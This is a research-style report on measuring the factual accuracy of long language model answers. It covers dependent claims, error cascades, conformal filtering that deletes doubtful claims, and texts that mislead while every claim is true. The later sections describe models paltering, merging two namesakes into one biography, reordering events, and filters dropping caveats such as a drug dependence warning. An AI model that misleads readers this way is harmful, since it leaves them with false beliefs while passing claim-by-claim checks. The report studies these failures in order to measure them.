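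Reasoning before answering made models more accurate on SALT, but made their confidence scores worse at separating correct units from incorrect ones. This problem may matter more as models improve, but it may not apply to scores based on agreement between repeated answers. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests on biographies, simple entailment worked about as well for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which both reason before answering, as for the other three models.

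## What changes when claims depend on one another?

Suppose that Mara Lindqvist, the invented scientist, never won the Holm Prize. Then three of the six claims about her are false: the year she won it, the reason she won it, and that she was the first woman to win it. Factual precision is therefore 50%. But the writer may have made only one mistake and then added details to it. A checker who leaves the two added details out of the count gets 3 out of 4, or 75%.

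The lower figure reflects the three false statements the reader receives. The higher figure is closer to how often the writer made a mistake. It also avoids penalizing detail, since the same mistake would have produced only one false claim if the writer had mentioned the prize and said nothing more about it.

Claims can depend on one another in several ways, and each causes a different problem for a system that checks them separately:

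| Relationship | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| One claim presupposes another | Being the first woman to win the prize presupposes winning it | One mistake counts several times |
| One claim is inferred from another | The writer infers from the years 1951 and 1988 that Lindqvist won before turning 40 | The conclusion may be true although a premise is false |
| Two claims contradict each other | Lindqvist was born in 1951, and Lindqvist was born in 1953 | Different pages may support each, so both pass |
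| Several claims share a cause of error | The writer took several details from a page about another Mara Lindqvist | One mix-up makes many claims false |

The inferred claim would pass an ordinary check if the real year was 1989, because Lindqvist would still have been under 40. But a mathematical argument is not sound if a step happens to be true but was inferred from a false one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires every step to follow from the earlier steps, the question and accepted facts. Its method for removing doubtful steps takes this requirement into account.

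A verifier's mistakes can have a shared cause too. If it runs one search for all six Lindqvist claims and misses the university's page, it may reject all six.

### How FActScore's annotators counted dependent claims

The earlier example of the "irrelevant" label comes from a sentence about television work in a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia. Min and colleagues list eight claims from that sentence. Four are supported, two are unsupported (that Garcia appeared in two of the programmes), and two are irrelevant (that each of those two programmes is a TV show).

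The sentence's precision is 4/8 (50%) if irrelevant claims count against it and 4/6 (67%) if they are left out. An automatic checker that checks each claim separately could also find support for the claims that the two programmes are TV shows, which may well be true whether or not Garcia appeared in them. Precision would then be 6/8 (75%). A dependent claim can therefore raise the score as well as lower it.

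About 14% of InstructGPT's claims and 10% of ChatGPT's received the "irrelevant" label, nearly always because of an earlier unsupported claim. Excluding these claims would raise both models' scores but narrow the gap between them only slightly, from 15.8 points to 15.0.

### Do early errors lead to later ones?

Min and colleagues suggest two reasons why precision was lower for claims that came later in the answers they tested. Biographies tend to open with details such as nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, so later claims may be harder to get right. Later claims may also build on earlier mistakes.

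*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) describes a similar pattern in summaries of long documents. The model is given the document in this task, so rare information in the training data is a less likely explanation.

In the SALT benchmark, Amit and colleagues found that when 15% of the earlier units in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were correct. This could just mean that some tasks are harder throughout. Their experiment with DNA sequences, in which they edited a model's partial answer, is better evidence that errors spread. Introducing errors lowered later accuracy more than correcting errors raised it. The accuracy of the whole answer so far had about twice as much influence as the accuracy of the last ten letters. Longer answers were less accurate even with the same share of earlier errors, but 95% of that decline came within the first 67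 letters.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tried a similar edit on factual questions. They asked three language models about obscure subjects and selected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The models did not correct themselves in any of these answers. The researchers replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

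However, replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well. No later errors appeared in 60.8% of the answers after this replacement, compared with 54.6% after the correction, a difference that could be due to chance. The models also answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked each one again separately, so they mostly lacked the right facts. An earlier study by Muru Zhang and colleagues used facts that models did have, and found that the models supported a wrong answer with claims they rejected when asked about them separately.

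Part of the improvement may come from how Sadi and colleagues chose the answers. They selected answers that had already gone wrong, so a new continuation was likely to contain fewer errors even if it started from the original wrong fact. Generating several such continuations would have shown how much of the improvement came from this selection.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in answers by Qwen3 models:

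| | Smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) | Larger model (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported after a supported claim | 74% | 29% |
| Unsupported after an unsupported claim | About 80% | About 50% |
| Ratio | 1.08 | 1.71 |

Chakrabarti takes the rising ratio as a sign that errors build on one another more in larger models. But the smallest model had a starting rate of 74%, so its ratio could not exceed 1.35. Neighbouring claims may also be wrong together because they concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti reduced the influence of hard topics by repeating the comparison on answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but this doesn't rule out differences in difficulty within an answer.

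The paper also concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but its own figures contradict this if "reliable" means making fewer errors. On a set of LongFact questions, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, and from 63% to about 72% for the smallest model. The larger model's share rose more, but the model was still far more accurate at the end.

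Errors that follow other errors may be harder to detect from a model's uncertainty. In Chakrabarti's tests, semantic entropy, a measure of that uncertainty, was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. There were also almost four times as many of these later errors as first errors.

### How dependence changes the arithmetic

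If an answer has twenty claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, its expected precision is 95% whether or not the claims are independent. But the chance that all twenty are true depends on how the errors are related. It is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if the errors are independent, and otherwise it can be anything from 0 to 95%.

The probability that every claim in an answer is true is 95% if errors always occur together, so that the claims are either all true or all false. It is 0% if every answer contains exactly one false claim, equally likely to be any of the twenty. These extremes are unrealistic, but the table shows how much can change while expected precision stays at 95%.

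| How the errors are related | Chance that all 20 claims are true | Chance of four or more errors | Standard deviation of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one error per answer | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Independent | 36% | 1.6% | 4.9 points |
| Correlation of 0.2 between any two claims | About 68% | About 10% | 10.7 points |
| All true or all false | 95% | 5% | 21.8 points |

The standard deviation measures how much precision varies from answer to answer. For *n* claims that each have probability *p* of being true, with correlation *r* between any two, it is:

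Standard deviation = √[*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*]

With *r* = 0.2, the twenty claims vary as much as about four independent ones would, because 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) is 4.2. Even hundreds of claims would be equivalent to no more than five independent ones, because the limit is 1 ÷ *r*, which is 5.

The two chances for a correlation of 0.2 also require an assumption about how reliability varies between answers. The table assumes a beta distribution, a common choice for varying probabilities. Under this assumption, correlation makes both perfect and very bad answers more common. Two models with the same average precision could therefore pose very different risks to a reader who sees only one answer.

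Dependence also matters when researchers compare models. Suppose they check 100 answers with 20 claims each. If they treat all 2,000 claims as independent, the 95% margin of error is about ±1 point. If claims in the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, the margin is about ±2.1 points, so an apparent lead of 2 points could easily be noise. Researchers can avoid this mistake by calculating the margin from the variation between answers.

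### The preface paradox

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, noticed that some authors admit in their prefaces that errors remain in the book. This is reasonable for an author whose readers found mistakes in earlier books. But the author then believes each statement in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false, and these beliefs cannot all be true.

Makinson tentatively suggests that each belief can be rational even if the whole set is not. Expressing the beliefs as probabilities removes the contradiction. Someone can be 95% sure of each of twenty independent claims and 64% sure that at least one is false. Similarly, a chatbot does not contradict itself if it expresses high confidence in every claim and also warns that its answer probably contains an error.

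Two acceptable claims do not always make an acceptable combination. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, describes the rule that they always do as "lossy", because some certainty can be lost with each combination. However the claims depend on one another, the chance that a combination is false is no greater than the sum of the chances that its parts are false. If two claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is therefore at least 90%. For ten such claims the minimum is 50%, and for twenty it is zero. If each of the twenty had a 99% chance of being true, the minimum would be 80%.

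Makinson considers three ways for the author to restore consistency. The author could drop the admission, but that would be overconfident. Deleting statements until an error is unlikely would leave a very short book. The best option is to recheck everything, but only until checking takes too much effort. After that, Makinson thinks it can be reasonable to live with the inconsistency if the book makes many statements.

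### Judging claims together

Checking claims separately can also waste evidence, because a page found for the claim about Lindqvist's job may settle the claim about the prize. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, combine the evidence for a whole answer in one probabilistic model. Their system splits the text, adds context to the claims and searches for passages much as other systems do. It then works like this:

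1. Each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true. Each passage starts with a high probability, such as 99%, which can be lower for a less reliable source.
2. A language model compares passages with claims. For each pair, it estimates whether the passage entails or contradicts the claim, and with what probability. In one version, it also compares the passages with one another.
3. An algorithm uses all these relationships to calculate a new probability for every claim. A claim counts as supported if this is above 50%.

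In an example from the paper, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If we assume both passages are correct, the weight for "true" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for "false" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the claim's probability is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31. Including the 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises it to 0.32. If the system then finds a third passage that contradicts the second, the second carries less weight. The claim's probability rises to 0.59, so it now counts as supported even though the third passage doesn't address it directly.

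Marinescu and colleagues tested the system on 157 ChatGPT biographies from Min and colleagues' study, using Wikipedia as evidence. In the table, F1 measures how well each method identified the supported claims, and the last column shows the average error in a biography's precision. All methods used the same Llama model.

| Method | F1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore's prompt | 0.64 | 27 points |
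| FActScore's prompt | 0.73 | 16 points |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | 0.71 | 23 points |
| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | 0.83 | 11 points |
| FactReasoner, also comparing passages with one another | 0.83 | 11 points |

FactReasoner's improvement came from comparing each claim with every passage. When it used only the passages found for each claim, it did no better than FActScore's prompt. Comparing the passages with one another didn't improve the results, which the researchers attribute to most related passages having the same meaning. They did not give the ordinary prompts all the passages, so doing that might achieve some of the gain without the probabilistic model.

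The results on other subjects are harder to interpret. For answers to history questions from Reddit, with Google as the evidence source, FactReasoner estimated precision at about 75%, compared with 66% with VeriScore's prompt and 82% with FActScore's prompt. These answers have no human labels, so nobody knows which estimate is closest to the true precision.

The method can also require many more language model calls than an ordinary verifier, which needs 31 for a biography with 31 claims. With three passages per claim, that biography could have up to 93 different passages. Comparing every claim with every passage would take 2,883 calls, and comparing the passages with one another would bring the total above 11,000. The real numbers would be lower because many claims in a biography lead to the same pages.

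FactReasoner also connects claims only through the passages they share. If a passage says that Lindqvist never won the Holm Prize, it can count against all three claims about the prize. But if the search finds only evidence against the year, the model does not represent that being the first woman to win presupposes winning. Comparing the 31 claims directly with one another would take at most 930 more calls. *FactCorrector* (2026), which builds on FactReasoner to correct long answers, describes a model that also has no direct links between claims.

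## Can doubtful claims be removed with a guarantee?

A program can delete the claims a model is least confident about, but someone has to decide how much confidence is enough. If the threshold is too low, errors remain, and if it is too high, little of the text does. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets such a threshold from labelled examples, so that the error rate stays within a chosen limit on average. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to long answers and called the result *conformal factuality*. It works like this:

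1. Collect questions like those the system will face, have the model answer them, and split the answers into claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto mainly use the number of times the claim appears in five further answers to the same question.
3. Have people label each claim as correct or incorrect.
4. For each answer, find its *safe threshold*, the lowest threshold at which every surviving claim is correct.
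5. Sort the safe thresholds and pick one near the top, using the formula below.
6. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below this threshold and have a language model turn the rest back into prose.

Suppose that one of the labelled answers is about the invented scientist Mara Lindqvist:

| Claim | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist was born in Bergen. | 0.95 | Correct |
| Lindqvist worked at the University of Oslo. | 0.90 | Correct |
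| Lindqvist was born in 1951. | 0.85 | Correct |
| Lindqvist won the Holm Prize in 1988. | 0.70 | Incorrect |
| Lindqvist won the Holm Prize for research on cod migration. | 0.60 | Correct |
| Lindqvist was the first woman to win the Holm Prize. | 0.30 | Unverifiable, so counted as incorrect |

The threshold has to be just above 0.70 to be safe, because a lower one would keep the claim with the wrong year. This threshold also removes the claim about cod, which is correct but scores lower than the claim with the wrong year.

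The threshold for new answers is the *k*th smallest safe threshold, where:

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here *n* is the number of labelled answers and α is the error rate the user will accept. With 99 labelled answers and an error rate of 10%, *k* is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the filter uses the 90th smallest threshold. If that threshold is 0.88, the filter deletes every claim that scores below 0.88.

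A new answer also has a safe threshold, but it is unknown because nobody has labelled the answer's claims. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any position when all 100 thresholds are sorted by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case it is at most 0.88, and every claim the filter keeps is correct.

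Mohri and Hashimoto prove that the chance of success is at least 1 − α. If no two thresholds are equal, the chance exceeds 1 − α by at most 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), or one percentage point here. A lower error rate requires more labelled answers. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99, and with exactly 99 the filter has to use the highest of their safe thresholds.

The proof holds however poor the confidence scores are. If the scores were random, though, false claims would often rank near the top, and the threshold would be so high that little text would remain.

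### What the 90% refers to

The method guarantees that, on average over similar questions, there is at least a 90% chance that all the claims it keeps in an answer are correct. The guarantee applies to whole answers, so a single wrong claim among twenty counts as a failure. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a looser version that allows a set share of the remaining claims to be wrong, but they found it helped little.

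The average also covers the different sets of answers that could have been labelled. A different set of 99 would give a different threshold, and the true success rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 points. A developer who labels one set and aims for 90% could easily end up with 87% or 93%.

The 90% guarantee holds on average, not for any particular answer or topic. The method could succeed 99% of the time on famous people and 70% on obscure ones, and a reader asking about an obscure person would have no way to tell that the lower rate applied.

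The guarantee also depends on the labels. If labellers accept false claims, the threshold may be too low and let errors through. Rejecting true claims may make the filter delete more than it needs to. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier research. Others have a language model label the claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, so strictly speaking its guarantee is that GPT-4o would accept everything the filter keeps.

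Finally, the guarantee assumes that nothing changes when a language model turns the remaining claims back into prose. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest also showing readers the list of claims, so that they can check the prose against it.

### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 requests for biographies, 50 questions typed into Google, and 50 mathematics problems. They randomly split each set in half 1,000 times, each time choosing the threshold on one half and checking it on the other. On average, the success rate was very close to the target.

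Only 25% to 30% of the original biographies were free of errors. Raising that share to 80% required deleting about half of the claims. Deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers to the Google questions from 78% to 93%. Deleting about a tenth of the steps gave a similar gain on the mathematics problems.

Later tests kept a much smaller share of claims. With a target of 80%, Rubashevskii and colleagues had to delete between 79% and 90% of the claims, depending on the topic and the model. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) reports keeping 24% of claims on the medical benchmark MedLFQA, with a target of 90% and Mohri and Hashimoto's scores. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports just 2% for the original method on the same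 benchmark. The gap suggests that the share kept depends heavily on details of the set-up.

The losses are heavy partly because an answer's safe threshold depends only on its highest-scoring false claim. If more than 10% of the labelled answers contain a false claim with nearly the maximum score, such as a wrong year that the model repeats every time, the threshold for a 90% target must also be close to the maximum. The filter then deletes every true claim with an ordinary score.

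### Thresholds that adapt to the question

Cherian and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5 answering a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. With the guarantee set at 90%, the original method deletes almost the whole answer. Their alternative lowers the guarantee for each question until about 70% of the claims can stay. For the vaccine question, this keeps nearly everything but lowers the guarantee to 63%.

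On the medical questions, the promised probability that an answer contained no errors ranged from 50% to 85% and was well calibrated. For example, when the promise was between 70% and 80%, roughly that share of answers had no errors. Readers can see how risky an answer is, but a 37% chance of an error is hard to accept in medical advice. Cherian and colleagues also trained a weighted combination of four confidence scores to preserve more text. With a fixed 90% target, it kept 39% of claims instead of 24%.

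Rubashevskii and colleagues keep the same target for every question but vary the threshold between questions. They train a small neural network to predict from a question's wording how strict the filter should be. They use these predictions to adjust the claims' scores, then set one threshold for the adjusted scores using a separate set of labelled answers. Because that set is separate, the overall guarantee holds even if the network's predictions are bad.

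They tested this on eight topics with a target of 80%. With a single threshold for all topics, the success rate for answers by Google's Gemma 3 ranged from 65% on artworks to 88% on films. With adaptive thresholds, it ranged from 78% to 81%. These measured rates don't guarantee the target for each topic, and the results varied more from one random split of the data to another.

The adaptive thresholds also didn't save much text. Gemma's answers kept an average of 4.8 claims, up from 4.6, and both versions deleted about 81% of the correct claims. The method mostly moves deletions from topics where the filter was too strict to topics where it was too lenient.

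Noh and colleagues' method, MACI, keeps more claims. Three language models rate each claim, and MACI combines their ratings into one score. It then multiplies the scores one by one, from highest to lowest, and keeps claims until the product would fall below a threshold. If the scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.9 would keep three claims. The full method sometimes keeps one more claim at random, to hit the target exactly. MACI sets a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as requests for medical information or for advice on what to do. This gives a guarantee for each group, but every group needs its own labelled answers.

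The table shows the share of claims that each method kept in Noh and colleagues' tests. "Conditional" is Cherian and colleagues' method with a fixed target.

| Questions and target | Original | Conditional | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical, 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical, 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Biographies, 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies, 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
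| Biographies, 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

Some of MACI's lead probably comes from having three models rate the claims, which would help the other methods too. Even so, MACI deletes three quarters of the claims in biographies to reach 90%.

Noh and colleagues object to weakening the guarantee for difficult questions, because high-risk uses need a fixed, low error rate. When they allowed Cherian and colleagues' method to weaken the guarantee on biographies, it kept 26% of the claims, and 72% of the answers were free of errors. MACI kept 28% of the claims, and 90% of the answers were free of errors.

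### When the questions or the model change

The guarantee requires new questions to resemble the labelled ones. Noh and colleagues deliberately violated this requirement by putting more of the easy medical questions in the labelled set and more of the hard ones in the test set. MACI's success rate fell to between 65% and 77%, depending on the group of questions, against a target of 80%.

They then estimated how much more common each kind of question was in the test and resampled the labelled answers to match. This raised the range to between 75% and 84%. With a target of 90%, the same correction brought all three groups to 89% or more, but in one group the share of claims kept fell from 55% to 27%. The correction also needs a sample of the new questions, so it can't help with a change that nobody has noticed.

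The guarantee can also fail when the model changes. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set thresholds using Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled claims from GPT-4, then applied those thresholds to answers from the small model Qwen3-4B. The success rate could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. A company may therefore need to label a new set of answers each time it updates its chatbot.

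Chen and colleagues also replaced some of the correct claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The success rate fell sharply, and fell further as they replaced more claims. Adding enough similar false claims to the labelled answers restored the success rate to its target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

### Keeping conclusions with their premises

The methods described so far judge each claim separately, so they may delete a premise and keep the conclusion. In an example from Rubin-Toles and colleagues, a model solves a problem about points on a straight line by writing two expressions for the slope, setting them equal and solving for an unknown. The original filter deletes the second expression but keeps the step that begins "Setting these equal", so the reader can't tell what the first expression is set equal to.

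Their solution is to have GPT-4o draw a graph with an arrow from each step to the steps that rely on it. At each possible threshold, the program removes the steps that score too low, then any step that has lost one of its premises. An answer's safe threshold is now the one at which the remaining steps are correct and each follows from the ones before it. The program chooses the threshold for new answers as before. In one version, a step's score also depends on the steps that rely on it, so high-scoring conclusions can help keep a doubtful premise from being removed.

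In tests on mathematics problems, the method kept close to 80% of the steps at a 90% success rate and nearly 90% at an 85% success rate. The original filter missed its targets under this stricter definition. With a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter. The other error-free solutions were correct but incomplete.

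The shortened solutions can also help the model try again. Its first attempts had an error rate of 28%. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave it the steps that survived their filter and asked it to fill in the gaps, the rate fell to 10%, compared with 26% when the steps came from the original filter. The guarantee does not cover the steps the model adds.

A poor graph doesn't necessarily break the guarantee, as long as people judge the remaining steps as a whole, but it may cause the filter to delete too much. GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions. Its graphs for biographies made no sense, and some contained cycles, perhaps because most claims in a biography don't follow from one another.

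Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) extend the idea to scientific text in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*. Their system checks each step as the model writes it, using fixed rules for things like conservation of energy and a neural network for less clear-cut matters. If a step fails, the model writes a different one, starting from the steps that already passed. With a 90% target, they report keeping 80% of the steps, compared with 65% when judging each step separately.

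On a set of physics problems, their system scored 91.7% on scientific validity but answered only 50.1% of the problems correctly, so a solution can pass the checks and still reach the wrong answer. These figures call for some caution because the paper is inconsistent in places. It gives GPT-4's accuracy on the same problems as both 43.5% and 45.8%, and its own system's accuracy in mechanics as both 52.3% and 54.4%.

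### Empty answers and lost caveats

All of these filters count an answer with no claims left as a success, because it contains no errors. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tested a filter with a 95% target on GPT-6 Luna's answers to Google questions. Only 17% of the answers had any content left after filtering. Of these, 89% were fully supported, compared with 65% of all answers before filtering.

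If empty answers count as successes, the success rate is about 98%, well above the target. But the share of questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer fell from 65% to 15%. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a similar problem on questions that require several searches. In two of its results, only 78% and 72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. A developer who reports the success rate should therefore also report how many answers were empty and how often the others were correct, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

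Another approach is to choose between whole answers instead of removing claims from them. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) generate 20 answers to each question and multiply the confidence scores of the claims in each one. They discard the answers whose product is below a threshold, then pick one of the rest at random or, with a small probability, reply "I don't know". If no answer passes, the system always gives that reply. They use labelled answers to set the threshold, and the average guarantee is the same.

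On mathematics problems, this produced complete solutions more often than the original filter did at high targets. On biographies, the answers it gave were longer than the filtered ones, and GPT-5.4 rated them more helpful. But it also refused more often, and its average rating was lower because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal. Human readers might disagree. The answers it gave were also slightly less likely to be free of errors.

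Deleting text can also make what remains misleading. When Mohri and Hashimoto asked GPT-4 about "John Estes", the response listed several people with that name, including a blues musician and an American football player, with a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only the musician. Each claim in it is correct, but someone asking about the football player would read about the wrong man and not be told that others share the name.

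The same could happen with a warning. One of Noh and colleagues' example medical answers compares two drugs and includes the correct claim that one of them, alprazolam, is more likely to cause dependence. If a filter deleted this claim and kept the drug's benefits, the result would count as a success. When the scores come from repeated answers, caveats the model often leaves out are especially likely to be deleted.

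People could instead label each shortened text as a whole and reject any that mislead. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof allows this because it works with any yes-or-no standard that an empty text passes. Under their definition, a threshold is safe only if every higher threshold is safe too. So if a warning scored lower than the claims it qualifies, and deleting only the warning made the text misleading, the safe threshold would have to be high enough to delete those claims too, and the filter could delete even more text. Labelling would also take much more work, since someone may have to read up to 20 versions of an answer with 20 claims.

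## How can a text mislead when every claim in it is true?

Factual precision depends only on whether each claim has support, so it can't measure false impressions created by how a writer selects, combines or orders true claims. Every statement in the table about the invented scientist Mara Lindqvist is true.

| How the text misleads | Text | False impression | What the text hides |
|---|---|---|---|
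| It merges two people | "Mara Lindqvist was born in Bergen in 1951 and played the cello in an orchestra." | One person did both | The cellist is another Mara Lindqvist |
| It reorders events | "Lindqvist joined the prize committee. The committee gave Lindqvist the Holm Prize." | The committee rewarded one of its own members | Lindqvist joined years after winning |
| It leaves out something important | "The university investigated Lindqvist for inventing data." | Lindqvist may well have invented data | The investigation found nothing wrong |
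| It suggests a link | "A fishing company funded Lindqvist's research. Lindqvist concluded that cod stocks were healthy." | The money influenced the conclusion | Nobody has found any such influence |

A claim-by-claim checker with good evidence could give all four texts 100%.

### What readers take a text to imply

People often communicate more than they literally state, which the philosopher H. P. Grice called *implicature*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks whether Barb is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." Alan will take this as a no, although Barb hasn't said no. If Barb does have to work but plans to go to the party anyway, her answer is misleading without being a lie.

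According to Grice, listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, so they expect what they hear to be true, relevant, clear, orderly, and informative enough. Alan therefore tries to figure out how Barb's work is relevant to the party.

The same expectations explain most of the false impressions in the table. Readers who expect events to be told in order assume that Lindqvist joined the committee before winning the prize. If they expect enough information, they assume that the writer would have said so if the investigation had cleared Lindqvist. If they expect everything to be relevant, they look for a reason the writer mentioned the fishing company.

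In Grice's best-known example, a reference letter for a philosophy job praises only the student's English and attendance. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy. If the student is brilliant, the letter is misleading even though both compliments are true.

Grice was interested in what a speaker means. It is unclear whether a language model means anything, so when measuring the truthfulness of its texts, it is more practical to ask what a reader would reasonably take them to mean.

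### Misleading people with the truth

Deliberately misleading someone with true statements is called *paltering*. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) distinguish it from lying, which uses false statements, and from passively leaving someone with a false belief. They asked 550 people online to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems.

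One group could tell the truth or lie by saying that the car had never had problems. The other could tell the truth or palter, which means misleading someone with true statements, by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble the week before, at −5 °F. The second group paltered more often (71%) than the first group lied (55%), even though lying gave an 80% chance of earning a one-dollar bonus and paltering only 60%. People also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie, at 4.05 against 2.12 on a seven-point scale.

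The sale was imaginary and the bonus small, so the experiment doesn't show how often people palter in real life. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied outright.

One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she was involved in collecting the data for the survey but not for the car experiment, and the fourth doesn't know.

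People who discover that someone has paltered are less forgiving, and Rogers and colleagues report that they judge it about as harshly as lying.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies the term "paltering" to language models and defines it as using literally true statements that are "intended to mislead". Intent is hard to establish for a model, and a text can mislead without it. For example, a model that mixes up two people called Mara Lindqvist misleads its readers whether or not it has anything like an intent to deceive.

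### Two people in one biography

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley and gave it passages from Wikipedia. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and an American football coach with the same name died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the FActScore is 100%, but a reader would think that one person lived from 1936 to 1970.

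Their remedy, *D-FActScore*, adds two steps before checking the claims:

1. Group the claims by the person they seem to be about, judging only from the text.
2. For each group, find the one Wikipedia page that fits best, and check every claim in the group against that page.

D-FActScore = number of claims supported by the page for their group ÷ total number of claims

Suppose a biography takes four claims from the page on Lindqvist the biologist and two from the page on Lindqvist the cellist. If the text reads as the life of one person, all six claims form one group. The biologist's page fits that group best and supports four of the claims, so the score is 67%. If the text makes clear that it describes two people, the claims form two groups, each with its own page, and the score is 100%.

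Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia, with an average of 4.6 pages per name. They had human annotators score 100 biographies from each of three models. The annotators also counted how many people a reader would think each biography described and how many it actually described.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | People the text describes |
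|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The score fell by 16.4 points for Llama, 8.7 for Tulu and 6.2 for ChatGPT. Llama also dropped from second place to third. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which ensured that the passages supported them, while Tulu was better at telling different people apart.

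These drops would be smaller for ordinary biographies, because the researchers chose names that are easy to confuse. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the human annotators, but its scores were up to 8 points too high.

The method also needs evidence already sorted by person. Wikipedia has a page for each Dick Hanley, but someone checking the biography of a PhD student might first have to work out which profiles and papers belong to the same student. Limiting the evidence to one page can also make the method reject true claims, as happened with Zamfir Arbore's newspaper job.

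Decontextualisation might catch some of these errors without a special score. "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" is false, so a verifier could reject it. But if the program that splits the text adds no context, or takes its context from the page about the football coach, the claim will still pass.

### True events in a false order

Reordering events can change who seems to have caused what. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If the text puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence, and the blame shifts to Amy.

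MontageLie is a benchmark built from 1,303 source texts, each with an accurate summary. About half the texts are from books and half from television scripts. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the previous ones.

The researchers varied how many pairs of events were in the wrong order. If events 1, 2, 3 and 4 appear in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, one of the six possible pairs is reversed, or 17%. The easiest false summaries to detect reverse 80% to 90% of the pairs, and the hardest reverse 5% to 15%. Two people checked a sample of 200 and found that nearly all kept the original summary's events but changed its meaning.

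A text can tell events out of order without misleading anyone, as in a flashback. The benchmark therefore also includes rewrites of every summary, true and false, that tell the story differently but keep its meaning.

The table shows how well several methods distinguished true summaries from false ones. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. FActScore and DoveScore, the researchers' own method, both used GPT-4o-mini.

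| Method | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.509 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 0.565 | 0.563 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 0.688 | 0.586 | 0.642 |
| DoveScore | 0.691 | 0.579 | 0.653 |

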